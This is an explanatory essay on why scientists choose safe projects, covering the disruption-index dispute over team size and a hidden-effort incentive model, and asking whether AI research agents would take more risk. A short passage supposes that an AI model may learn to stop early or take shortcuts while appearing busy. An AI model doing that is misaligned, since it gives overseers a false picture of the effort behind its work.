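# Why scientists play safe, and whether AI researchers would: career incentives, shared credit and appetite for risk

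## What it means for research to be conservative

Research is conservative when researchers choose safer or more incremental projects than those that would advance knowledge fastest. Writers on science policy have long complained of this, and they usually attribute it to scientists' circumstances. A scientist who needs a job, a share of the credit and the next grant has good reason to prefer a project that is sure to yield something. Companies and universities now also give research tasks to AI systems, which draw no salary and never come up for tenure. Whether these systems would be bolder depends on which of the usual explanations is right for people, and on what replaces a career for a researcher that is a running copy of an AI model.

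There is no sharp line between conservative and bold research, but the extremes are easy to recognise. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) uses a zoologist documenting the features of a new species of newt in Costa Rica as an example of conservative research, and a physicist attempting a new unifying theory as an example of bold research. The zoologist will almost certainly get the findings published in a journal, while the physicist probably will not and may get a reputation as a crank.

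### Risk, novelty, disruption and value

People who agree that science is too timid often mean different things by it. Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom on the many meanings of risk: "Whatever it is, people think we don't have enough of it." In Undark's *Risk Aversion in Science Stifles Innovation* (2026), another biologist, Brandon Ogbunu, uses "risk" to mean a willingness to overhaul scientific publishing, hiring and promotion. For a choice between two projects, rather than a reform of institutions, research risk has the narrower meaning of the chance that a project yields nothing usable.

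Failure in this sense rarely sets science back. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, compare the time and equipment a project uses to the price of a lottery ticket, and a losing ticket mostly leaves knowledge unchanged. Some projects carry almost no research risk. A Cochrane review, which collects and jointly tests the results of many studies of one medical treatment, is practically certain to be published, and doctors find it useful. Other projects miss their aim but still yield something. The team behind IceCube, a South Pole detector for particles from outer space, first placed its instruments in ice that was too shallow and full of bubbles, then realised it had built a very sensitive detector of exploding stars.

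Novelty is how far an idea departs from what people already know. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) points out that it depends on the discipline and the body of knowledge used for comparison. In *Funding risky research*, Franzoni (2023) argues against using novelty as a stand-in for risk, since many risky lines of work are old and are risky because so many attempts have already failed. James Allison's work on cancer is an example. Allison had spent years on antibodies that block CTLA-4, a molecule that dampens the immune response. By the 2000s, rival ways of turning the immune system against tumours had disappointed or harmed patients, clinicians doubted the whole approach, and drug companies had lost interest. Allison continued with the same line of work, which was risky even though it was no longer new. US regulators approved the resulting drug in 2011, and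 Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018.

*A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) separates novelty, the chance of success and value in a mathematical model. Questions lie along a line, and each known answer allows a guess about nearby questions. The answers follow a Brownian path, a continuous random walk, so guesses get worse with distance. At a distance *d* beyond the last known answer, the variance of the guess is proportional to *d*. At a distance *d* from one of two known answers that are *X* apart, the variance of a guess between them is proportional to *d*(*X* − *d*)/*X*, which is smaller because both answers inform the guess. Novelty is the distance to existing knowledge. An answer very close to a known one adds little because the guess was already good, while a very distant one leaves a wide gap where guesses are still poor. The value of a discovery is therefore highest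 at an intermediate distance.

In this model, the chance of success also depends on how hard researchers choose to work. Beyond the edge of existing knowledge, more novel questions are less likely to be answered, but in a short gap between two known answers they are more likely to be. Within such a gap, the more novel question is worth more and only slightly harder to study, so the researcher puts in more effort.

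Disruption differs from novelty. A result is disruptive when later researchers use it instead of the work that came before. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, take Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers as their example. Its seven references were all works that any young logician of the time would have cited, so a measure of novelty based on unusual combinations of sources would rate it as conventional. Yet it replaced the prevailing idea of what logic rests on and prepared the way for the computer. Their example of the reverse is an imagined "microwave TV", which would be new but would replace neither the microwave nor the television. Scholars usually measure disruption with the disruption index, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when later papers cite a work without citing what it built on.

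How novelty relates to disruption also depends on the kind of novelty. *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) distinguishes between papers that differ greatly from others in their subject and papers that join a new, crowded topic. A paper of the second kind is unlikely to make earlier work obsolete, because it adds to work that many others are already doing.

The fourth is value, which is how much a result helps people decide, act or make further discoveries. None of the other three guarantees it. Alexander Fleming was doing routine bacteriology when mould in an old dish led to penicillin. The statistician John Ioannidis told Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015) that synthesis and step-by-step progress may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation. Counting new or disruptive papers is therefore a doubtful way to judge whether scientists are too cautious.

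### One scientist and a hundred

Suppose a scientist can choose between two three-year projects. Project A is a careful measurement that is certain to produce a modest result, worth 1 unit of knowledge. Project B tests an odd idea. It has a one in ten chance of producing a result worth 20 units, and otherwise produces nothing. On average, B yields 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, twice as much as A.

A scientist who needs a result to renew a three-year contract should still choose A, because B carries a 90% chance that the contract will end. This is livelihood risk, the chance that a researcher loses income, a job or standing because a project fails. It is separate from the research risk that causes it. A longer career offers limited protection. Few employers would wait for a tenth attempt, and even after ten projects like B, a scientist would still have a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of never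 having succeeded.

In a field of a hundred such scientists, if all of them choose A, the field gains 100 units. If all choose B, about ten succeed and the field gains 200 units on average. It does worse than with A only if fewer than five succeed, which happens about 2.4% of the time, and the chance that nobody succeeds is about 1 in 38,000. So a gamble that would be reckless for one scientist is close to a safe bet for the field. The sociologist James Evans told Inside Science that scientists would need to spread their choices over a range of risks, "like a venture capitalist", to bring their interests closer to those of science.

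The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently and that B is the better bet. If all hundred scientists test the same odd idea, they succeed or fail together, and the field again has a nine in ten chance of getting nothing. If B's odds were 1 in 25, it would yield 0.8 units on average, and a scientist who chose A would be right. Seeing many safe projects in a field therefore doesn't establish that its scientists are conservative unless we also know what they turned down. In the same article, Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices, raised a similar doubt, suggesting that cautious choices might be rational on scientific grounds, with no fault in the incentives. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) also acknowledges that a field doesn't need everyone to gamble.

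A scientist's interests diverge further from the field's when other people get the benefits of the work. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, a "moonshot", a discovery far from anything known, brings little at first, but later researchers gain much of the benefit because they have another known result to build on. O'Connor mentions a related free-rider argument, in which every scientist wants risky experiments done, but by somebody else. O'Connor also describes how a field can become cautious without anyone choosing caution. Students from successful laboratories go on to found their own, and they can continue a steady line of work more easily than they can repeat a supervisor's lucky breakthrough, so cautious research spreads.

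Three pressures push the individual towards project A:

- **Job security.** Universities often judge researchers on what they have published within a few years, and Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers (2021), in *Funding Risky Research*, note that many hold posts whose salary they must raise from grants themselves. A failure can end a career before a later success has time to rescue it.
- **Shared credit.** Scientists work partly for credit, that is, for citations, prizes and standing, and the members of a team have to divide it. A member may get only a slice of the glory if project B succeeds, but loses the full three years if it fails.
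- **Funding.** Agencies usually score proposals one by one before anyone has done the work, so project B looks weak even where it would suit a broad portfolio. Large laboratories also need the next grant to keep going and to retain their staff, as Turner and Chubin (2020) describe.

All three involve a principal, the person or body that a worker acts for and that sets the task and the rewards. A scientist's principals include the university and the funder, who see results but not the effort or risk behind them. Economists call this hidden action, and Gross and Bergstrom (2024) have modelled it formally.

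### What an AI instance is

A large language model is a program that predicts which word or part of a word is likely to come next in a passage, using patterns from an extremely large body of writing (Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues, *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, 2026). Training stores these patterns in a file of numbers, and an operator can run many copies from the same file at once. An AI instance is one running copy, with its own task and its own context, which is the text it has received and produced so far. Two instances of one model can work on different problems without exchanging any information, and an operator can close either when its task is done.

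A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. It usually consists of one or more models with tools, such as literature search and a way to run code. Jimenez and colleagues describe a possible division of labour in which one agent proposes explanations, another looks for flaws, another tests predictions against data, and a controller coordinates them.

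AI instances have principals too. *From Social Brains to Agent Societies* lists the end user, a company and the model's developer as candidates, and a single instance may serve all three. For example, a chemist at a drug company might ask an agent for a new compound. The chemist might welcome a long shot, but the company might want results to show by the end of the quarter, and the developer has already shaped the model's habits in training.

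That training has several stages. The model first learns to predict text, much of it written by people, including the published scientific record. Preference training then moves the model towards answers that human or AI judges prefer. Developers commonly have judges compare answers, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences so that it can score far more answers than people could read. The model may also train on outcome rewards, which depend on whether, or how well, it completed a task, such as writing a program that passes its tests or producing a valid proof.

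In AI training, a reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the model, making behaviour that scored well more likely in future. It is not pay. An instance working in a laboratory may receive no reward at all, but earlier rewards can still shape how it acts.

### Three explanations of caution

One view is that AI instances have no reason for caution because they have no careers. An instance has no rent to pay and no tenure committee to face, so it has no livelihood to risk, and the argument for project A no longer applies. *What fully automated firms will look like* makes a broader case about companies, where the workers would be AI copies that cost little to produce and don't pursue private aims at the firm's expense. It also predicts a worse conflict of aims at the top, between an all-knowing AI chief executive and the shareholders. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built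 For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that highly capable AI scientists could reduce the risk aversion that keeps people away from long and uncertain problems.

The opposing position is that training and instructions give AI researchers new reasons for caution. Bisht and colleagues also argue this about current systems, on the grounds that judges tend to prefer familiar ideas, so preference training pulls a model's ideas towards the consensus. The procedure around the model can have a similar effect. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, observes that automated systems have to rate their own ideas and often do so by agreement with established results or by simulated peer review. An idea that broke with the existing framework would score badly on both. Instructions and budgets can encourage caution more directly, since a principal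 who demands a usable result by Friday has in effect asked for project A.

A third possibility is that cautious-looking work reflects limited ability. A system that cannot think of project B will propose A every time, whatever its incentives. Jimenez and colleagues hold that AI is superb at extending and combining what is already thinkable, but that reframing a problem remains a human strength. Bisht and colleagues point to gaps in the training text, since laboratories rarely publish their failures or write down their practical know-how. Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, a physician who found in the 1840s that cholera deaths in London fell with height above the Thames, and blamed bad air. A program trained on Farr's records could have predicted the next outbreak well, but the records had no column for a microbe in the water.

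Bisht and colleagues limit their argument to the natural sciences, where experiments are slow and hard to interpret. They do not dispute claims of autonomous discovery in mathematics, where software can check a proof in seconds. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists the claim that AI "can only recombine what it has seen" among the common responses to AI research. Turing reached a disruptive result while citing seven conventional references, which is a reason to be wary of that claim.

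Projects A and B can help to tell the explanations apart if a model is shown both, with the odds and payoffs written out, and asked to choose for the good of the field. Picking B from a list takes very little ability, though inventing it may take a great deal. A model that still picks A is therefore probably showing the effect of its training or its instructions, and rewording the task would help to separate those two. If it picks B but never proposes anything like it unprompted, limited ability becomes a better explanation, though preference training might also have made such proposals rare. If the no-career position is right, the model should pick B from the list and, if it is able to think of such projects, propose them unprompted too. However, a model's choice on paper may differ from what it does as a research agent that has to spend a week's computing budget on a nine-in-ten chance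 of nothing.

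## Whether large teams really do safer work

If shared credit and the need to win grants make scientists cautious, large teams should be the most cautious, since they divide credit among more people and have more salaries to cover. The best-known evidence that they are comes from the disruption index, which is calculated from citations. Researchers still disagree about whether that evidence reflects how large teams work or only how they write their reference lists.

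### How the index works

To score a paper, the index sorts later papers into three groups. Let *n*ᵢ be the number that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, *n*ⱼ the number that cite both the paper and at least one of those works, and *n*ₖ the number that cite at least one of those works but not the paper. Then

*D* = (*n*ᵢ − *n*ⱼ) / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ + *n*ₖ)

Suppose a paper describes a new way to date lake sediments and cites one earlier paper, on the standard method. Over the next twenty years, 12 papers cite only the new paper, 4 cite both, and 24 cite only the old one. The index is (12 − 4)/(12 + 4 + 24) = 8/40 = 0.2, so the new paper is mildly disruptive. If 4 papers had cited only the new paper and 12 had cited both, the index would have been −0.2.

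Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, illustrate the two ends of the scale with two physics papers cited about equally often. A 1987 paper introduced self-organised criticality, a theory of how systems such as sandpiles reach a state where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche of any size. Most later papers cite it without its sources, so it scores 0.86. A 1995 paper reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted in the 1920s. Later papers almost always cite it alongside Bose, Einstein and other forerunners, so it scores −0.58. Wu and colleagues call work with a negative score developmental. Such work can still be excellent science. The condensate experiment earned Wolfgang Ketterle a share of the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics.

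### What happens as teams grow

Wu and colleagues analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. In all three, the average disruption score fell with each additional team member. The gap was widest among the most disruptive work: 8.6% of solo-authored papers were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers by teams of ten. Yet teams of ten were 50% more likely than average to write one of the most cited papers. Large teams also drew on more recent and more popular work than solo authors and small teams did.

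The decline persisted when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, allowing for the year and the broad field. Bold people may prefer to work in small teams, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because an author's fixed traits, such as a lifelong taste for odd ideas, are the same whether the author writes alone or with nine colleagues.

The comparison doesn't rule out other differences between the two papers. A biologist might catalogue genes with thirty colleagues and write up a strange hypothesis alone. In that case the project determines the size of the team, and adding colleagues would not have made the hypothesis less strange. The main analysis adjusted only for ten very broad subject areas, which would miss a choice of this kind, although a check on a smaller sample with finer measures of topic gave similar results. An author may also be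 both more cautious and more in demand as a collaborator at fifty than at thirty.

Wu and colleagues attribute most of the decline to team size itself, and suggest that large teams have more to lose. In their account, a large team needs a steady flow of funding and success to "pay the bills", so it is more sensitive to the loss of reputation and support that follows a failure. This is livelihood risk for a whole team. They do not test the idea, but cite a 1961 essay by the historian Thomas Kuhn on measurement in physics, a 1998 book on organisational change and, for the related claim that small groups gamble more, Clayton Christensen's business book *The Innovator's Dilemma*. Their data do not record what any team stood to lose, although the researchers do find that small teams with government grants score much like large ones.

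They also cite experiments in which people in large groups came up with fewer ideas and rejected outside views more often. These habits could make a team's work more conventional even if nobody feared for their job. This matters for AI because AI instances working in a group have no salaries to protect but might still talk each other into agreement.

### The dispute over reference lists

The index depends heavily on what a paper cites. Suppose the lake sediment paper had also cited a popular statistics paper. Two of the 12 papers that cited only the lake sediment paper also cite the statistics paper, and so do 160 papers that have nothing to do with lakes. Now *n*ᵢ is 10, *n*ⱼ is 6 and *n*ₖ is 184, so the index drops from 0.2 to 4/200 = 0.02, even though the science is the same.

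Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, found a real case close to this thought experiment. In 2011 the journal PNAS began publishing some articles in a longer, online-only format. These averaged 57 references, compared with 41 in its ordinary articles, but had similar team sizes and citation counts. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference. In the journal Nature, the average list grew from 7 references in 1970 to 51 in 2020, so comparisons across decades are especially unreliable.

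Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026) that this flaw had produced the whole small-team advantage. They analysed 47 million papers and found that the average index falls steeply as reference lists grow to about 30 items, then levels off near zero. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations almost unchanged. This destroys any real pattern of disruption, yet about 85% of the fall remained.

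Next, to make the reference lists comparable, they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors, and recalculated the index. It now rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty. This shows that the original pattern is fragile, but the procedure may overcorrect. Solo papers keep all their references, while a larger team's paper can lose the work it built on and so look more original than it was. Huang and Xie call the exercise a diagnostic and say that it does not identify a cause.

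The link between team size and the length of reference lists is also less simple than the argument suggests. In Huang and Xie's own figures, solo papers had longer lists on average than papers by three authors in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The average can mislead, because solo authors also write many papers with very short lists, which get the highest scores. But this pattern means the problem lies mostly with short lists, some of which may belong to editorials and comments.

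Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure, the one-reference disruption index or 1D. It calculates the disruption index for each reference as if that were the only one, then averages the results, so a long reference list no longer piles up citations in a single denominator. On this measure, the average score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. To validate it, they tested how well it picks out papers that experts had honoured, such as those behind Nobel Prizes. Given a random Nobel paper and a random ordinary paper, 1D ranks the Nobel paper higher about 98% of the time, against 73% for the old index. For the discoveries that the journal *Science* named as breakthroughs of the year, the old index's figure was only 26%, below the 50% expected by chance.

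Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Lingfei Wu had also led the 2019 study. The three researchers looked at 511 Nobel papers, 107 of which the old index rates as developmental. The new measure gives 106 of those 107 a positive score, which would make almost every prizewinning discovery disruptive. The 1995 condensate paper goes from −0.55 to +0.61, even though the paper extended another group's success with rubidium atoms to sodium.

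The cause is arithmetical. If *N* later papers cite the paper in question, a reference can contribute a negative score only if more than half of those *N* papers cite it too. A reference with fewer than *N*/2 citations can never do so. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, and 1D gives them all equal weight, so the obscure ones pull the average up. The lake sediment paper shows both problems. Suppose that the second reference is an obscure thesis that nobody else ever cites, instead of the popular statistics paper:

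| References in the lake sediment paper | Old index | 1D |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard method and popular statistics paper | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Standard method and obscure thesis | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Lin and colleagues also question the validation. Nobel papers are unusually common at both ends of the old scale, so ignoring the minus signs raises its success rate from 78% to 89% in their sample. A measure can therefore recognise important papers well but be poor at separating those that replace earlier work from those that build on it. This is a serious objection to 1D because the dispute is about that distinction.

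Lin and colleagues' evidence on team size supports a narrower claim than their title. Among papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references, those with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the most developmental 5%, especially if they had ten or more authors. This shows that large teams do more work that strongly consolidates earlier results, and that the length of reference lists doesn't fully explain the difference, but not that large teams do less of the most disruptive work, which was the more striking claim in 2019. Lin and colleagues also report no consistent link between the old index and the length of reference lists. That is hard to reconcile with the PNAS comparison and the shuffled citations, though the discrepancy may depend on how many very short lists a study includes.

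### How much is left to explain

The effect had begun to look small even before this exchange. Wu and colleagues mostly reported percentiles, which rank a paper against all others. Petersen and colleagues point out that most papers have scores very close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others in the ranking. They reanalysed 7.8 million papers using the scores themselves and adjusted for the numbers of references and citations. The difference between teams of 2 and teams of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), and the larger teams scored higher.

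The direction of that result depends on how long citations are counted. Petersen and colleagues counted them for five years after publication. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced the positive result with a five-year window, but found that larger teams again scored lower with ten years or more of citations. The result reversed in the same way when they compared five-year and twenty-year scores for a single set of 676,831 papers from 2005. Work by small teams often takes longer to attract attention, so a short window misses part of its influence.

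In the preprint *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) tried to settle the matter by running every reasonable version of the analysis. They combined the choices on which the two camps differed, such as the citation window and the treatment of outliers, with several variants of the index, which gave 320 statistical models. Larger teams scored significantly lower in 222 of them and significantly higher in 38. The researchers then kept only the 60 models that compared papers by the same author, controlled for citation counts and used a citation window of at least ten years. Larger teams scored lower in 58 of these and significantly higher in none.

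However, the average difference between a team of two and a team of seven was only about 5% of a standard deviation, and the largest estimate was about 8%. By comparison, the gap between a typical author and one in the most disruptive tenth was 30%. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that small and large teams contribute about equally for practical purposes. LMU Munich's *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2026) summarises the published version, also from 2026, in similar terms, saying that the direction of the effect holds up but the effect is too small to guide policy. The preprint covers papers from 2000 to 2005, about four-fifths of them in biology and medicine, so the effect could be larger elsewhere.

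Half of the 60 models also controlled for the number of references, so long reference lists probably don't explain the remaining difference. The choice of project might, and Leibel and Bornmann add that small teams may be more common in countries or institutions that support risky work. The habits of large groups could also contribute. Career pressure, through fear of losing funding or reputation, would therefore explain only part of a difference that is already very small on average.

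The effect of team size on the extremes is less certain. The number of exceptional papers can differ a lot even when the averages differ little, and a field may depend on a few such papers for much of its progress. The later studies deal mainly with averages or with the most developmental work. It is still unknown whether the gap between 8.6% and 1.4% would remain if the papers compared had reference lists of equal length.

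### Why disruption is not a measure of risk

Even a large and undisputed gap in disruption would not show that large teams play safe. Research risk depends on which project a team chooses, but the index measures how later authors cite published papers. If a hundred teams each try something with a one in ten chance of success, and ten other teams each try something certain to work, both groups will produce about ten papers. If later authors cite those papers in the same way, both groups will get the same score, although only the first group took any risk.

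These studies also miss some published failures, because they leave out papers that nobody has cited. According to Huang and Xie, 39% of solo papers are uncited, compared with 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. The difference might mean that solo authors take more risks and fail more often. It might also arise because ten authors have ten chances to cite their own paper later.

Risky work can also be developmental. Physicists made the first Bose–Einstein condensates about seventy years after the prediction, and any team that tried could have failed. Because success confirmed an old theory, the 1995 paper reporting it ranks among the least disruptive 3%. Disruptive work, on the other hand, might carry little risk, as when a laboratory makes steady, predictable progress on a better instrument that then replaces the old one. Wu and colleagues found that words such as "tool", "device"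 and "technique" are more common in the titles of disruptive papers. *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* argues that a high disruption score may not even reflect an advance, because it can result from superficial novelty or from a field splitting into groups that don't read each other.

Disruption and risk are probably still related. Wu and colleagues found that, at almost every team size, disruptive papers were more likely than developmental ones to end up among the least cited 10%. Trying to replace existing work therefore seems to carry a greater risk of being ignored. But a project can also fail by never producing a paper, and citation counts are little help in estimating how often that happens. To find out whether large teams avoid risk, researchers would need records of the projects that teams considered, including those they rejected or abandoned.

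## Hidden effort and the fear of having nothing to show

Citation data don't show which projects scientists turned down, but a mathematical model can show when turning down a risky one would be sensible. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) build such a model, starting from what other people can see of a scientist's work. A curriculum vitae lists publications but not hours worked or bold attempts that failed. Supervisors may know how hard someone works, but in academic science they mostly reward people for the standing of their published results.

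Because a scientist's effort is largely hidden, a failed project could mean that they took a worthwhile risk and were unlucky, or that they did very little. Rewarding failure generously would therefore also reward idleness, but rewarding only success makes risky projects unattractive. Gross and Bergstrom argue that scientists play safe largely because of this conflict.

### Risk, effort and reward

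In the model, each scientist carries out one project and chooses its risk, *r*, and how much effort, *e*, to put into it. Nobody else sees either choice, and both run from 0 to 1. Risk is the chance that the project yields nothing publishable even at full effort, and riskier projects are worth more when they succeed. More effort makes a good result more likely but leaves the scientist less free time. Taking more risk doesn't reduce free time, since a risky project is assumed to be no harder work than a safe one.

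The project produces a result of value *v*, which is zero if the result is unpublishable. The scientist then receives a reward *w*(*v*), which stands for pay, jobs and prestige together. The scientist's payoff is

π = E[*u*(*w*(*v*))] − *c*(*e*)

where E means the average over all possible results, *u* is the satisfaction (or utility) that a reward brings, and *c*(*e*) is the cost of effort. Livelihood risk enters through *u*, which rises more and more slowly as rewards grow. If *u* is the square root of the reward, for example, a scientist prefers a certain reward of 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2.

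The principal is the scientific community as a whole. Its customs determine how much prestige scientists get for a paper in a leading journal or for a failed attempt. The community wants the customs that suit its members best, subject to three constraints. First, total rewards cannot exceed what society provides, which depends on how much science the community produces. Second, a better result must never earn less than a worse one. Third, because nobody else can see a scientist's *r* or *e*, scientists will choose the levels that give them the highest payoff under those customs.

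Gross and Bergstrom compare the community with an imaginary planner who faces the same limits but puts scientific output first and scientists' wellbeing second.

### A worked example

Suppose that a project succeeds with probability *e*(1 − *r*) and that a successful one is worth *r* on average. Average output per scientist is then *er*(1 − *r*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at *r* = 1/2 and *e* = 1. Utility is the square root of the reward minus 0.1*e*² for effort, and society provides rewards equal to the value of the science.

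A scientist who puts full effort into a project with a risk of 0.5 will fail half the time, and so will one who puts 62.5% effort into a project with a risk of 0.2. Someone who sees only the failure cannot tell the two apart.

Gross and Bergstrom report the output under each arrangement and plot the reward schemes. The other figures below follow from solving their equations.

| | Community's own scheme | Planner's scheme | Visible effort |
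|---|---|---|---|
| Risk chosen | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Effort chosen | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Average output | 0.203 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward for a failed project | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Reward for a minor result (value 0.1) | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Reward for a major result (value 1) | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Scientist's payoff | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

If the community could see effort, it would give everyone who did the work the same reward of 0.25, whatever the result. Scientists would have no reason to fear failure and would take the best level of risk, even if the community couldn't see that risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Gross and Bergstrom (2023) admit that a flat reward gives each scientist only a weak reason to pick the best risk, because one person's project barely changes the total. They propose tying a small share of the reward to the value of the result.

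When effort is hidden, scientists would have no reason to work for a flat reward, so publishing has to be rewarded more than failing. That premium pushes them towards projects that are sure to produce a paper. The planner offsets this with very large rewards for major results and almost nothing extra for trivial ones, but half of all projects then fail and earn their authors 0.03. The community prefers a gentler scheme, which loses 19% of the possible output but leaves its members better off.

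Scientists in this model would therefore vote to keep their caution rather than correct it as a mistake. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that this explains why funding agencies ask for risky proposals but also ask applicants what their last grant produced.

The 19% is an illustration, since the cost of effort and the shape of utility are invented. The direction of the effect is better supported, because Gross and Bergstrom prove, under some mild technical conditions, that risk falls below its best level whenever effort affects only the chance of publishing. They do not prove this for the more realistic case in which effort also makes a published result more valuable. In their numerical example of that case, output under the community's scheme was even lower, at about 0.174.

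### A worker with no livelihood at stake

Now suppose that the worker is indifferent to livelihood risk, so that utility simply equals the reward. Effort stays hidden, and the community pays each result exactly its value, with nothing for failure. The payoff becomes

π = *er*(1 − *r*) − 0.1*e*²

Its slope with respect to risk is *e*(1 − 2*r*), which is zero at *r* = 1/2. At that level of risk, its slope with respect to effort is 0.25 − 0.2*e*. This is positive for every *e* up to 1, so the worker puts in full effort. Output returns to 0.25, even though nobody has seen the effort or the risk.

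The scheme works because the worker gains exactly what science gains. If a scientist with square-root utility faced the same rewards, the average satisfaction from a success would be proportional to √*r*, so the scientist would choose *r* = 1/3, the risk that maximizes (1 − *r*)√*r*. Effort would still be at its maximum, but output would fall to 2/9, or about 0.22, entirely because the scientist fears ending up with nothing.

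An AI instance might therefore differ from a human scientist because it has no livelihood to protect and because software can log what it does. Either reason alone would remove the distortion in this model, but each holds only under certain conditions.

Having no livelihood to lose makes a worker more willing to take risks only if its rewards are proportional to the value of its results. For an AI instance, the nearest equivalent is the reward used to train the model. To make that reward proportional, developers would need to measure the value of a discovery, which may take years to become clear. A pass-or-fail reward would not be enough. The algebra also assumes a worker that weighs rewards evenly. Training does not guarantee this, and a model that learned from the writing of cautious people may have picked up their caution.

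The clash Gross and Bergstrom describe arises only because scientists would rather not work so hard. If they didn't mind the effort, the community could give everyone the same reward and ask for the best project. The problem could remain with AI instances even though they don't get tired, because a model may have learned to stop early or take shortcuts. Its principal would then face much the same difficulty as an employer with an idle employee.

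### What a log can reveal

Human scientists could make their effort visible too, but few want to. According to Musser, scientists who billed their hours as lawyers do might have more job security and take more risks. Bergstrom told Musser that most academics would object, and did not want anyone "counting face time". In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Curry, director of strategy at the Research on Research Institute, doubts that effort has to stay hidden and suggests that better line managers could track it and perhaps reward it directly.

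Monitoring an AI instance is much easier. The software around it can record every search, every program it runs and every failed attempt. A principal who reads the log can see whether the instance did any work.

The quality of the work is harder to see. In the model, effort is whatever raises the chance of a good result on a given project, which is not the same as activity. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which applies hidden-action theory to AI assistants, also treats effort as a single hidden number, but acknowledges that an assistant makes many choices: which tool to call, how often to retry, how much of its memory to consult and whether to ask the user.

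Imagine three AI instances that each use a week's computing budget to look for a compound that blocks an enzyme, and find nothing. The first ran the same test repeatedly with trivial changes, which is obvious from its log. The second tested forty well-chosen compounds. The third tested forty that an experienced chemist would have ruled out on the first day. To anyone but a chemist, the second and third would look equally busy. Curry similarly notes that a person's failed project may be evidence of incompetence as well as of risk or sloth.

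Rewarding the activity in the log could make matters worse. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that rewarding what is easy to measure draws effort away from what is hard to measure, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies their argument to research. If developers rewarded a model for the number of experiments it ran, they would probably get many quick experiments and few slow, well-designed ones.

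Unlike universities, operators can run the same model on the same project many times to check whether a failure was bad luck. If three of fifty copies find a compound, the other 47 may have been unlucky. If all fifty fail, the project may have been hopeless or the model may lack the skill, and operators can't tell which from the log alone. Repetition also multiplies the cost, so it is more practical for a cheap simulation than for a month of laboratory work.

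Logs should therefore reduce the conflict between encouraging effort and encouraging risk, but not remove it. A principal who can easily detect plain idleness from the logs could be more lenient about failure. To be as lenient as the model's flat reward requires, the principal would also need an expert's judgement of whether the work was well done.

### Where the model stops applying

Gross and Bergstrom assume that all scientists are alike. Real scientists differ in ability and in their taste for risk, and at first each scientist is the only one who knows their own. Gross and Bergstrom expect these differences to make a good reward scheme even harder to design, but they don't model them. Copies of one AI model fit the assumption better than people do, at least when the copies have the same tools and instructions.

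The model also gives each scientist only one project. Over a career, a scientist can combine safe projects with risky ones, and can often get something useful out of a failure. Curry objects that the model assigns an unpublishable result a value of zero. A failed study can save others from repeating it, if they hear about it.

A series of projects also builds a reputation, but wanting to protect it doesn't necessarily make people cautious. Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility*, shows why with a small model. Suppose colleagues give a researcher a 50% chance of being competent. Competent researchers succeed in 60% of risky projects, and others in 20%. A success then raises the colleagues' estimate to 75%, and a failure lowers it to 33%. Since successes happen 40% of the time, the average estimate after the project is still 50% (0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33%). If the value of a career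 is proportional to reputation, taking on a risky project doesn't change that value on average.

Scientists play safe when a loss of reputation hurts them more than an equal gain helps. They can become willing to take risks when an average record would leave them without a job, because a bad record would be little worse. Musser reports that a student told Bergstrom the contest for academic jobs was so hard that the student, "almost certain to lose", was willing to gamble aggressively.

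Researchers may also play safe when failures leave no trace, because they get no recognition for having tried. With Registered Reports, a journal accepts a study based on its design, before anyone knows the results. Lukyanov therefore expects this format to encourage risk-taking, especially among researchers with high reputations. Gross and Bergstrom agree that it could, but note that reviewers, who must approve the design in advance, may reject ideas that depart from the mainstream.

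The most important limit here is that Gross and Bergstrom apply their model only to people who work alone or in small teams. They explicitly exclude huge projects such as space missions and particle physics experiments. Coordinating so many people makes their effort plain to the rest of the field. By the model's logic, visible effort should free such teams to take the best level of risk, so the model cannot by itself explain why large teams would be cautious. If they are, there must be other reasons, such as how members share credit or how much money a failure would waste.

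### Contracts that reward success and forgive failure

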